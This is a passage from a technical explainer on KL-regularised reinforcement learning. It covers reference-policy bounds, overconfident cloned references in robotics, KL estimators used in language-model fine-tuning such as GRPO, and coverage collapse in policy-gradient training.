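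To guarantee an error of at most ε, the learner can set β = ε(1 − γ)/(κD), provided this is below 1. A sufficient number of updates is then

80κ²S²A²D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

When κ is smaller, the penalty can be stronger for the same error, and the number of updates falls with the square of the penalty coefficient. Here are the values for four actions.

| α | Probability of optimal action | κ | Error bound, relative to uniform | Iteration bound, relative to uniform |
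|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.14 | 57% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 60% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 67% | 44% |
| 0.75 (uniform) | 0.25 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 6 | 300% | 900% |
| 0.875 or more | 0.125 or less | no bound | none | none |

The error column compares references at the same β, and the iteration column compares them at the same target error.

A reference can be far from the optimum and still improve on the uniform guarantee, as long as it picks the optimal action with probability greater than 1/A. κ depends only on A(1 − α), which is how many times more often than chance the reference picks the optimal action. With 1,000 actions, a reference that picks the optimal action 1% of the time has α = 0.99, but κ is only 1.05.

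The reference can be better than chance on average and still not help, because κ rises steeply near the point where the bound fails. Suppose a problem has four actions and ten states, and the reference has α = 0.5 in nine states and 0.87 in the tenth. Its average α is 0.54, well below the uniform reference's 0.75. But κ is 26 in the tenth state, which raises the average κ to 3.8, almost twice the uniform reference's value.

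### How much a very good reference can gain

κ is above 1 for any number of actions, and a uniform reference has κ = 2. So even a perfect reference improves the error bound by a factor of at most two and the iteration bound by a factor of at most four. Moskovitz and colleagues describe the gains over the log barrier as relatively small.

Part of this ceiling comes from a loose step in the proof. Before simplification, the factor is 1/(2A(1 − α) − 1) + α. The first term accounts for unfinished optimisation and the second for the penalty's pull away from the optimal action. Moskovitz and colleagues replace the second term with 1. If we keep α, the factor for four actions is 1.75 for a uniform reference, 0.83 at α = 0.5 and 0.14 for a perfect reference. The error bound is then about 12 times smaller with a perfect reference than with a uniform one, and the iteration bound is about 150 times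 smaller as long as β stays below 1.

If the reference is almost perfect, which few are in practice, a very strong penalty can work better than a weak one. Training then amounts to imitating the reference, and a second bound in the paper falls towards zero as α shrinks and β grows.

Moskovitz and colleagues also bound the number of updates for a learner that starts as a copy of the reference. This bound is proportional to the average α, so it falls to zero for a perfect reference. However, it has extra factors of 1/(1 − γ) and one over the smallest probability of training starting in any state. With ten equally likely starting states and γ = 0.9, these multiply to 100, so the guarantee is better than the uniform one only if α averages less than 0.01.

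### A poor bound does not mean poor training

All of these results are very loose upper bounds. For ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee for the uniform reference requires at least 51 trillion updates. The better reference reduces this to 44% of that number, but this doesn't mean training will take 44% as long. A larger bound doesn't prove that training will be slower, either.

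In the two-response example, if the reference always gives the worse response, then α = 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. The slope is π(1 − β − π), so at β = 0.1 a learner that starts by giving each response half the time improves until it gives the better one 90% of the time. With a uniform reference it would reach 95%. But a learner that starts by giving the better response once in 3,000 attempts has a slope of only 0.0003 and barely improves. α is the same for both learners because it measures how far the reference is from the optimum, not how far the learner is from either.

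A poor reference does much more damage under reverse KL than under forward KL. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on long reasoning tasks, considers problems where the only reward comes at the end and is at most R. It proves that if the reference earns any reward with probability p, the total variation distance between the tilted policy and the reference is at most (exp(R/β) − 1)p. With R = 1, β = 0.2 and p = 1/10,000, this distance is at most 0.015, so even the tilted policy, which is the exact maximiser under reverse KL, succeeds no more than 1.5% of the time. In a one-step problem with the same numbers, the maximiser under forward KL succeeds about 80% of the time.

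The κ bounds therefore may not hold for the standard reverse-KL objective. Galashov and colleagues tried both directions of the KL on a task where their robot walked to a series of targets, and found no significant difference. But their reference was useful on that task, and the two directions differ most when the reference almost never does the right thing.

### Choosing one reference for many tasks

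For a family of tasks with the same states and actions, Moskovitz and colleagues look for the reference with the smallest average total variation distance from the tasks' optimal policies. In each state, this reference always takes the action that is optimal in the largest share of tasks. They argue that if the average distance is below 1 − 1/A, this reference will give faster convergence and lower error than a uniform one, on average across tasks.

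That conclusion doesn't follow from the κ bound when tasks disagree. Suppose a state has four actions, and the first is optimal in 70% of tasks and the second in 30%. The majority vote always picks the first, so its average distance is 0.3, far below the threshold of 0.75. But in 30% of tasks it has α = 1, where the bound fails. Although a reference that mixes the two actions 70:30 has a larger average distance, 0.42, its κ is 1.22 in the first group of tasks and 1.71 in the second, so its guarantee is better than the uniform reference's in every task.

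The 70:30 mixture is also the kind of shared policy that Distral learns. Moskovitz and colleagues state that minimising the average KL divergence also gives the majority vote, but this is true only when all the tasks agree. If they disagree, the mixture minimises the average KL divergence from the optimal policies to the reference, and this average is infinite for a reference that never takes the second action, which some tasks need.

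Their algorithm, total variation policy optimisation (TVPO), uses a softened vote. It solves one task at a time with the current reference, records the solution's top action in each state, and averages these records over all the tasks so far. A softmax turns the averages into the next reference. Its temperature falls as tasks accumulate, so the reference starts close to uniform and moves towards the majority vote. In their experiments the temperature is exp(−k/10) after k tasks. With two actions, if the first five solutions all have the same top action in a state, the reference gives that action a probability of 84%.

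A reference estimated from K tasks can be further from the optimal policies than the true majority vote. Moskovitz and colleagues bound the extra distance by a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√K, plus twice the average error in the task solutions. Adding tasks can't remove the second term, so a reference learned from badly solved tasks may stay poor.

### The tree experiment

Moskovitz and colleagues tested TVPO on a small decision tree, where the agent starts at the root and goes left or right until it reaches a leaf. Each task places rewards at random among the same four leaves, all in one distant subtree. Every optimal policy makes the same four choices to reach this subtree, and only the last two choices depend on the task. An agent that chose at random would reach the subtree once in 16 attempts, while one that followed a reference that gave each shared choice a probability of 84% would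 reach it about half the time.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained agents on five tasks in sequence, for 80,000 steps each, and repeated the run with 20 random seeds. They first compared TVPO with a log barrier, an entropy bonus and no regularisation. They then made rewards rarer and compared TVPO with three methods that learn a reference by gradient descent: Distral, a forward-KL penalty and a reverse-KL penalty. TVPO solved the tasks most consistently.

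After five tasks, all the learned references favoured the correct direction at the root and were close to uniform at the top of the reward subtree. TVPO's reference gave the correct direction at the root a much higher probability than the others did. TVPO updates its reference only after it has solved the task. The KL methods update theirs throughout each task, so their references are also trained on the learner's early mistakes, which vary from task to task and push the reference towards uniform.

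To check this explanation, Moskovitz and colleagues reran the reverse-KL method but delayed the reference's training within each task, while the old reference continued to regularise the learner. Average final reward rose as the delay grew, then dropped slightly when too few steps remained for the reference to learn. At least some of TVPO's advantage therefore comes from the timing of the updates rather than from using total variation instead of KL.

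The tree suits this kind of method unusually well, because the choices that are hard to discover are the same in every task. The experiment also doesn't vary α in a controlled way, so it shows that a good reference can help but doesn't test the formula for κ.

### When the next task is different

In *Minimum Description Length Control*, Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2022) examine what happens when tasks have less in common. Their method favours simple references and allows more detail only as evidence from several tasks accumulates. They prove that the reference's average loss approaches that of the best single reference at a rate of 1/√K, and they use the κ bound to argue that learning on new tasks speeds up accordingly. If the tasks' optimal policies differ, however, even the best single reference remains some distance from them.

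In one set of their experiments, an agent controls a cart with a pole attached and must either balance the pole or first swing it up from a hanging position. When nothing restricted the reference's complexity, the reference essentially copied the policy from the previous task. The agent then did very well on swing-up with sparse rewards if it had just learned another swing-up task, but never learned to swing the pole up if it had just learned to balance it. This is direct evidence that a reference can block learning, which an upper bound cannot provide. References with restricted complexity avoided the problem, and performance on the hardest task improved as the agent saw more tasks.

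The reference can also be a policy cloned from expert demonstrations. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that, with N near-optimal demonstrations, both the KL divergence from expert to reference and the number of further samples sufficient to find a near-optimal policy shrink as 1/N, up to logarithmic factors.

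## What happens to the gradient when the learner is far from the reference?

Training changes the learner's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that raises the regularised objective fastest. A change in the parameters alters the KL divergence in two ways: it shifts the log-ratio of each response, and it shifts how often the learner gives that response. If ℓ(y) is the log-ratio log [π(y)/π₀(y)] and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, then

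∇KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) + Σ π(y) ℓ(y) ∇log π(y)

The sum without ℓ(y) is zero, because the probabilities always add to one and raising some must lower others. Including the reward, the gradient of the objective is

∇J = average of [r(y) − β ℓ(y)] ∇log π(y) over the learner's responses

The vector ∇log π(y) points in the direction that makes y more likely, and it is multiplied by the reward for y after the penalty.

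In a policy with a separate softmax score for each response, the slope of J with respect to the score of y is

π(y) [(r(y) − r̄) − β(ℓ(y) − KL)]

where r̄ is the learner's average reward and KL is its average log-ratio. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward term in the brackets cannot exceed 1, but the penalty term has no upper limit. At β = 0.1, the penalty outweighs any possible reward once a response's log-ratio is more than 10 above average. In a response of 1,000 tokens, an excess of 0.01 per token is enough, and in long training runs the log-ratios can build up until the penalty dominates.

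With two responses whose rewards differ by 1, the gradient with respect to u is π(1 − π)[1 − β(u − u₀)], where π is the learner's probability of giving the better response, and u and u₀ are the learner's and the reference's log-odds in favour of it. The penalty term is larger than the reward term only when the learner favours the better response more than the tilted policy does. This never happens to a learner that starts at the reference and takes small, exact steps. Suppose instead that the learner starts by giving each response half the time, while the reference gives the better one once in a million attempts. At β = 0.1 the bracket is 1 − 1.38 = −0.38, so training makes the better response less likely until the learner gives it only about 2% of the time. The optimiser is working correctly, because the tilted policy is so close to the reference that it also gives the better response only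 about 2% of the time.

### References that are too confident

In robotics, an action is usually a set of numbers, such as joint torques, and the policy is often Gaussian. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) show in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that, for such policies, the KL penalty can destabilise training if the reference is too confident. Their references are clones of an expert, trained on recorded demonstrations to predict the expert's actions.

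For a single number a, suppose the reference has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ in some state. Then

log π₀(a) = −(a − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) − log σ₀ + constant

and the slope of this with respect to a is −(a − μ₀)/σ₀². The learner computes its action from its own mean, its own standard deviation and random noise, so the training software can pass the slope back to the parameters. The penalty pulls the action towards the reference's mean with a strength of

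α(a − μ₀)/σ₀²

where α is their penalty coefficient, unrelated to the distance α of the previous section. If the action is 1 away from the mean, the pull is α when σ₀ = 1 and 100α when σ₀ = 0.1. The immediate reward can pull the other way, but its strength doesn't depend on σ₀. Rudner and colleagues found that the gradients used to train the Q-function grow in the same way, since Q-values include future penalties.

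The KL divergence between the two Gaussians also grows as 1/σ₀²:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − 1/2

Here μ and σ are the learner's mean and standard deviation. As σ₀ approaches zero, the reference concentrates on a single action and the divergence grows without bound. This is the continuous version of the infinite penalty for a response that the reference never gives. The numbers become too large for a computer to store well before σ₀ reaches zero.

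Clipping the gradient would prevent the overflow, but it wouldn't change which policy maximises the objective. Suppose a one-step problem has a Gaussian reference with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the reward rises with the action at a constant slope g. The optimal policy is then a Gaussian with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ₀ + σ₀²g/α, where α is the KL coefficient. When g = α, the optimal mean is 1 away from the reference mean if σ₀ = 1, but only 0.01 away if σ₀ = 0.1. A reference with a small standard deviation therefore keeps the learner close to the reference mean, even where that mean is a bad action.

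### Why cloned policies become overconfident

A confident reference does no harm in states where the expert's behaviour is known. In other states it should be uncertain, so that the learner is free to explore, but a cloned neural network tends to be confident there.

The usual way to clone an expert is to train a network by maximum likelihood. The network outputs a mean and a variance for each state, and training makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. This constrains the variance only in the demonstrated states. Rudner and colleagues found that the variance in other states fell steadily during training. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the variance was small along the expert's trajectories and close to zero away from them.

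An entropy bonus during cloning partly reduced the collapse of the reference policy's variance away from the demonstrations, but left patches of high variance in odd places. Penalising large network weights didn't prevent the collapse, and too strong a penalty made the network fit the demonstrations poorly. An ensemble of networks still collapsed in some regions. Replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, made the pull towards the reference grow as 1/σ₀ instead of 1/σ₀². However, the Laplace distribution's scale also shrank in regions away from the data, and the learner never learned to open the door.

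To measure the effect on training, Rudner and colleagues took a reference whose mean actions earned 60% of the best possible return and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. For a gap of 1, these variances give pulls of 100α, 200α and 1,000α. On simulated walking tasks, smaller variances led to larger penalties and gradients, and returns fell or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

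This confirms the derivation, but lowering a constant variance is much like raising α, so the result could just mean that the penalty was too strong. Another of their experiments rules this out more convincingly. On the door task, they gave every reference the same mean, which opened the door about 80% of the time by itself, and varied only how the variance changed from state to state. The learner succeeded almost every time with variances from a Gaussian process, but with variances from neural networks, including ensembles, it succeeded at most 20% of the time and then got worse. The variances from the cloned networks and ensembles never fell below about 0.01, so a floor on the variance isn't enough.

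### The Gaussian-process remedy

A Gaussian process predicts the action in a new state from the actions in similar demonstrated states. If no demonstration is similar, the variance of its prediction returns to a preset level. Suppose there is one demonstration, the preset variance is 1, and the similarity between two states at distance d is exp(−d²/2). The variance at distance d from the demonstration is then 1 − exp(−d²).

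| Distance from the demonstration | Reference's variance | Pull for a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 100α |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.6α |
| 3 | 0.9999 | α |

The learner follows the expert closely near the demonstration and is much freer to deviate from it elsewhere. No single value of α could produce this behaviour if the variance were constant.

Rudner and colleagues tested the method on three simulated walking tasks, with 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, and on two tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand, with 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each. It beat all the other methods on the walking tasks and matched or beat them on the hand tasks, which gave a reward only for success. On the door-opening hand task, it reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions, while AWAC, the previous best method, needed four times as many. On one walking task, it did as well with a single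 demonstration as with all 15.

The main drawback is the extra computation. On that task, a round of training that otherwise took 12 seconds took 16 with 1,000 data points and 47 with 15,000. The time to evaluate the reference grows with the square of the number of data points, so the method suits small sets of demonstrations.

### Estimating the KL of a language model

A language model has no variance to collapse, but its reference can still give very low probabilities to some responses. An exact KL divergence, like an exact mirror-descent update, would require a sum over all possible responses, so developers estimate it from the responses that the learner generates during training. Three estimators are common, and Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explained the reasoning behind them. For a response y from the learner, let ρ = π₀(y)/π(y). The estimators are

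k1 = ℓ = −log ρ

k2 = ℓ²/2

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition, but individual values vary a lot and can be negative. k2 is never negative and varies less, but it is a biased estimate. k3 adds ρ − 1 to k1. If the learner can give every response that the reference can, the average of ρ over the learner's responses is Σ π₀(y) = 1, so k3 has the same average as k1. The added term makes k3 non-negative and cancels most of the noise when the learner is near the reference.

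This advantage can disappear when the learner is further from the reference. The table shows the average and standard deviation of each estimator for a single sampled response, using the three-response example with reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Learner | True KL | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the reference: 0.11, 0.80, 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.001 ± 0.045 | 0.001 ± 0.002 | 0.001 ± 0.002 |
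| Tilted policy at β = 0.1 | 0.184 | 0.184 ± 0.44 | 0.112 ± 0.23 | 0.184 ± 29 |

The tilted policy gives the bad response only once in 87,000 attempts, but when it does, k3 is about 8,700. These rare values contribute more than half of k3's average, so an estimate from a few hundred responses will usually miss them and come out at about 0.084, less than half the true value.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, compared the estimators on random policies over 100 options. k3 had the lowest error overall, but the two policies were only moderately far apart. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a different way to reduce the noise in k1, by averaging exactly over all possible next tokens at each position in a sampled response.

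### In the reward or in the loss

The value of the estimate matters when developers monitor the KL or use it to adjust β. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes a controller, used in the first project to fine-tune language models from human feedback, that raised β when the measured KL was above a target and lowered it when the KL was below. But the learner's updates depend on the gradient, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient.

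Developers can put the estimate in either of two places. They can subtract it from the reward, where the software treats it as a fixed number that multiplies ∇log π(y). Or they can add it to the loss, the quantity that the software differentiates and minimises. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, set out a framework that connects the two. The full gradient of an average is

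average of [estimate × ∇log π(y)] + average of [∇estimate]

Putting the estimate in the reward gives only the left-hand term, and putting it in the loss gives only the right-hand one.

The derivative of k1 is ∇log π(y), which averages to zero, so k1 adds only noise when used in the loss, although it gives the correct gradient when used in the reward. The derivative of k2 is ℓ(y)∇log π(y), which averages to the KL gradient, so k2 works as a loss even though its value is a biased estimate of the KL.

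For k3, the derivative is (1 − ρ)∇log π(y). The 1 averages to zero, which leaves

−Σ π(y) [π₀(y)/π(y)] ∇log π(y) = −Σ π₀(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π₀ ‖ π)

This is the gradient of the forward KL. A learner with k3 in its loss therefore moves toward the forward-KL optimum instead of the tilted policy, as Tang and Munos confirmed on the 100-option problem. They also point out that the penalty comes entirely from the term ρ − 1, which was added only to reduce noise. Doubling that term would double the penalty's strength without changing the estimate's average.

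This table shows how strongly each version changes the probability of a single sampled response, before multiplying by β. Positive values lower the probability and negative values raise it.

| Learner's probability ÷ reference's | k1 in reward, or k2 as loss | k3 as loss | k3 in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/10 | −2.3 | −9 | 6.7 |
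| 1/1,000 | −6.9 | −999 | 992 |

With k3 as a loss, the pull towards the reference levels off at 1 when a response is far more likely under the learner than under the reference. At β = 0.1, a response whose reward is 0.2 above average therefore keeps becoming more likely, however improbable it is under the reference. With the correct gradient, the penalty would outweigh that reward once the log-ratio was more than 2 above average. If the learner samples a response that is far more likely under the reference, k3 pushes very strongly to make it more likely, whether the response is good or bad.

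When k3 is in the reward, it has the wrong sign for responses that the learner gives too rarely. It penalises them, which makes them rarer still and increases the penalty. The average gradient is the gradient of the reverse KL minus the gradient of the forward KL, so this version pushes the forward KL up.

Most software applies these formulas to each token separately. Tang and Munos explain that such a token-level loss ignores how one token affects the divergence at later tokens. The full gradient for a token uses the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response.

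### Samples from an older copy of the learner

GRPO puts k3 in the loss. It also makes several updates from each batch of responses, so most updates use samples from a slightly older policy, π_old. Correcting the estimate for this requires an importance weight, w = π(y)/π_old(y). Zhang and colleagues point out that this weight is missing from GRPO's KL term.

Including the weight also fixes the direction of the penalty. The weight depends on the learner's parameters, so differentiating w × k3 gives

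w(ρ − 1 − log ρ)∇log π(y) + w(1 − ρ)∇log π(y) = w ℓ(y) ∇log π(y)

which, averaged over samples from π_old, is the gradient of the reverse KL. The Chinese developer DeepSeek adopted this correction for its model V3.2. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), explains that the uncorrected k3 gives unbounded weight to tokens that have become much less likely under the learner than under the reference, and that the resulting noise makes training unstable. For example, suppose the reference and the old policy both give a token a probability of 0.1, and the learner now gives it 0.0001. The uncorrected multiplier is −999, while the corrected one is 0.001 × (−6.9), or about −0.007.

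*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines k3's value with k2's gradient, which is correct for fresh samples. With older samples, k2's gradient is also biased, though generally less than k1's or k3's.

### Comparisons in training

The choice between k3 as a loss and the correct gradient may matter little when the learner is close to the reference. Tang and Munos used each to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with β = 0.001. Both methods reached about the same reward at a given KL. They suggest that the learner stayed close enough to the reference for the two directions of KL to nearly agree. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with the KL divergence as the only objective. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence, k3 barely reduced it, and a gradient for whole responses reduced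 it the most.

In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference between the estimators with diffusion language models, which refine a whole response at once instead of writing it token by token. For these models, the estimators must use the log-ratio of the whole response, which k3 exponentiates. In training on Sudoku puzzles, the reward stayed low with k3 and collapsed to zero with k1, while with k2 it improved steadily and reached the highest level.

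Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with k1 or k3, in the reward or in the loss, at β from 0.05 to 1. Training was often unstable with k1 in the loss. With k3 in the reward, it collapsed partly or completely at every β, as the estimator's wrong sign there would suggest. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward scored higher. The table gives the average relative improvement of k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss, with the Qwen figures at β = 0.05.

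| Model | Mathematics | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

The two versions penalise the same log-ratio differently, so their penalties may differ in strength even at the same β, which could explain some of the gap. Shah and colleagues also put the estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient with either k1 or k3. At β = 0.1, every version with a correct gradient beat k3 in the loss alone, which suggests that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimator.

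None of the four versions has a correct gradient when the model is trained on responses from much older copies of the learner. In experiments with such responses, training without a penalty was sometimes unstable, and using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it.

Zhang and colleagues compared their corrected gradients with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps and tested it on three American mathematics competitions.

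| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% | 33.5% | 91.1% |
| DAPO | 54.4% | 44.7% | 93.8% |
| Corrected forward KL | 59.4% | 47.0% | 94.9% |
| Corrected reverse KL | 45.4% | 52.6% | 94.1% |

The corrected methods beat GRPO on every test, but they also included other improvements, such as DAPO's selection of problems by difficulty. Neither direction of KL was consistently better. The reverse version scored 9 points below DAPO on one AIME exam and 8 points above it on the other. Zhang and colleagues also regularly replaced the reference with the current learner, so the scores provide little evidence about what happens when a fixed reference is far from the learner.

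The KL penalty can hurt performance even when its gradient is correct. In Shah and colleagues' experiments on MATH, scores fell as β rose. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, it did best with no penalty. DeepSeek also found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics.

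## Why can training stall even when it is tied to a good base model?

Training can stall for a long time even when the gradient is correct, the base model often gives the best response, and a KL penalty ties the learner to that model. Huang and colleagues trace such stalls to coverage collapse, in which the learner's probability of giving an optimal response falls close to zero early in training, even though its average reward keeps rising. They study plain policy gradient (REINFORCE), which takes small steps along the gradient of the regularised objective J. PPO and GRPO, two common algorithms for fine-tuning language models, build on this method.

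### How the best response loses ground

Suppose a softmax policy has a separate score for each response, and the learner starts at the reference. All the log-ratios are then zero, so the penalty's gradient is zero too. The score of response y therefore changes at the rate π(y)(r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward, which is 0.82 in the three-response example. The rates below are per unit of training time, which is the learning rate times the number of steps.

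| Response | Probability | Reward minus average | Rate for score | Rate for log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.018 | −0.027 |
| Runner-up | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.064 | 0.019 |
| Bad | 0.1 | −0.82 | −0.082 | −0.127 |

A response becomes more likely only if its score grows faster than the average, weighted by the learner's probabilities, which is 0.045 here. The best response has the largest advantage, but the learner gives it so seldom that its score grows at only 0.018, so it becomes less likely. Average reward still rises, at 0.011, because the runner-up replaces the bad response faster than it replaces the best one.

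Mei and Osband (2026) explain in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* why the runner-up gains so much. The bad response pulls the average reward below 0.9, so the runner-up is above average. Without the bad response, the average would lie between the two good rewards and the runner-up's score would fall.

The best response therefore recovers once the bad one is rare enough. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives a sufficient condition for three responses. In this example, the condition is that the best response is 4.5 times as likely as the bad one. If the learner trains without a penalty at a learning rate of 1/5, the best response's probability falls from 0.10 to about 0.076 over roughly the first 150 steps, while average reward climbs to 0.89. The probability then starts to rise. This loss is mild, but other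 problems make it far worse.

### A problem that takes exponentially many steps

Huang and colleagues construct a one-prompt problem for any target error ε up to 1/64.

| Responses | Reward | Probability under the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε bad responses | 0 | 1/2 in total |

The base model's coverage is 6, so it needs six attempts on average to give the best response. The learner starts at the base model and follows the exact gradient with a constant learning rate α of at most 1/5. The penalty coefficient β can have any value, including zero. Theorem 2.1 states that if the learner's reward is within ε of the best at every step from T onwards, then at some earlier step t

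C(πₜ) = exp(Θ(1/√ε)) and T = Ω(C(πₜ)/(α√ε))

where C is coverage, Θ means "of the order of" and Ω means "at least of the order of". So the learner must first pass through a policy with exponentially worse coverage than the base model's, and the number of steps is at least proportional to that coverage. Until coverage reaches this level, average reward rises at every step.

The full version of the theorem gives constants. T is at least exp(1/(4√ε))/(630α√ε) with a penalty and at least 2 exp(1/(16ε))/(315α) without one. At α = 1/5, the bounds are as follows.

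| ε | Minimum steps with a penalty | Minimum steps without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 680 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 10²⁷⁰ |

Collapse goes so much further here because the bad probability is spread over many responses. Each is so rare that its own score barely moves, so the bad responses disappear mainly because the runner-up's score climbs, which also pushes down the best response. A simplified calculation that ignores the small reward gap and the movement of the bad scores shows the effect. Let u and v be the probabilities of the best response and the runner-up, each divided by the total for the bad responses. Then log u and log v grow at rates proportional to u and v, with the same multiplier, so 1/u − 1/v stays at its starting value of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. This means u can never exceed 2/3, however large v becomes. The best response is always rarer than all the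 bad ones together, so it vanishes along with them.

In the actual problem, the reward gap of 3ε slowly weakens this tie, but Huang and colleagues prove that u stays below about 4 until coverage has collapsed. Recovery is then very slow. When the learner almost always gives the runner-up and there is no penalty, the log-odds of the best response against the runner-up grow at a rate of about 6ε times the odds. If ε is 0.001 and the odds start at 1 to 1,000, the best response needs about 850,000 steps at α = 1/5 to catch up.

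Huang and colleagues also ran a variant that shows the effect more clearly. It had a reward gap of 0.2 and 100 bad responses, and the base model gave the best response one time in 16. They set the penalty just weak enough for the tilted policy to earn a reward slightly above 0.99. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the learner's reward plateaued for a long time and first reached 0.99 at step 7,364.

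### Why a small gradient does not mean success

For a smooth concave objective, a nearly zero gradient means that the learner is close to the maximum, as long as the maximum is not too far away. Average reward is not concave in the scores, but for a single prompt with one best response, Mei and colleagues prove a weaker substitute, the gradient-domination inequality:

(best reward) − (learner's reward) ≤ (length of the gradient)/π(best)

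A Łojasiewicz inequality limits the learner's shortfall in reward to at most the gradient's length divided by the probability of the best response. A gradient of length 0.001 therefore guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.002 if the learner gives the best response half the time, but allows a shortfall of 1 if it gives that response once in 1,000 attempts. No better proof can remove this dependence on the probability of the best response. For example, if three responses have rewards of 5, 4 and 4 and probabilities of 0.002, 0.498 and 0.5, the learner misses almost a whole unit of reward, yet the gradient's length is only about 0.0024.

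From this inequality, Mei and colleagues show that plain policy gradient with no penalty has an error of at most 5/(c²t) after t steps at a learning rate of 2/5, where c is the lowest probability of the best response during training. Good base coverage guarantees that this probability starts high, but it can fall far lower during training. With a uniform start over K responses, c is at least 1/K, so the collapse never occurs in theories that assume a uniform start.

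Small differences in the starting policy can greatly change how long training takes. Mei and colleagues ran the method on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the learner was close to the optimum after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the learner first came to favour the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

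### The penalty is either too strong or too weak

In Huang and colleagues' problem, every response other than the best earns at least 3ε less reward. To be within ε of the best reward, the learner must therefore give the best response at least two thirds of the time, which makes it at least twice as likely as the runner-up. Under the base model it is half as likely as the runner-up, so the ratio of their probabilities must rise at least fourfold. The tilted policy multiplies this ratio by exp(3ε/β), so β can be at most 3ε/log 4, or about 2.2ε. If the penalty β is any larger, the learner never stays within ε of the best reward.

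A penalty this weak has little effect until the learner has moved very far. If the odds of the best response against the runner-up have fallen by a factor of exp(ℓ), the penalty adds βℓ to the best response's relative net reward. The total effect over the whole fall is of order βℓ², which is small until ℓ is around 1/√β. Since β must be of order ε, coverage is by then exponentially worse in 1/√ε. Without a penalty, only the reward gap favours the best response, and its total effect is of order εℓ, so the collapse can continue until ℓ is around 1/ε. A fixed penalty therefore limits the collapse, but too late to prevent a stall.

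The three-response example has the same conflict on a smaller scale. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02 lets the tilted policy favour the best response. But at the low point of the unpenalised run, where that response's probability is 0.076, a penalty with β = 0.02 would add only 0.008 to its relative net reward, compared with a reward gap of 0.1.

This argument applies only to reverse KL. With a forward-KL penalty, the κ bound of Moskovitz and colleagues still guarantees convergence in a polynomial number of steps. Their bound extends a result from Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues' *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019). In Huang and colleagues' problem, the base model gives the best response far more often than chance, so κ is close to 1 and about 80/ε⁴ steps are enough. This guarantee is very loose, and at ε = 0.0001 it is much larger than the reverse-KL lower bound, but at ε = 0.00001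 it is smaller than that bound by a factor of about 10¹³.

### Why mirror descent avoids the collapse

Mirror descent converges quickly on the same regularised objective because it uses a different update. Its first update from the reference raises the three responses' scores in proportion to their rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, regardless of how often the learner gives each response, so the best response gains on both of the others. If the learner starts at the reference, the best response also gains on the others in every later update, so the learner's coverage never gets worse.

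Plain policy gradient also converges linearly with a penalty, but it can be extremely slow. For a uniform reference, Mei and colleagues prove that each step multiplies the error by at most 1 − αβπ_min, where π_min is the learner's smallest probability for any response. With α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and π_min = 0.00001, this guarantees only that the error halves every 3.5 million steps. The corresponding factor for mirror descent, 1/(1 + βs), doesn't depend on π_min.

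In Huang and colleagues' problem, training stalls because of the way plain policy gradient uses the rewards. The base model's samples contain enough information to solve the problem easily. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, misses the best response only about 1% of the time with N = 25.

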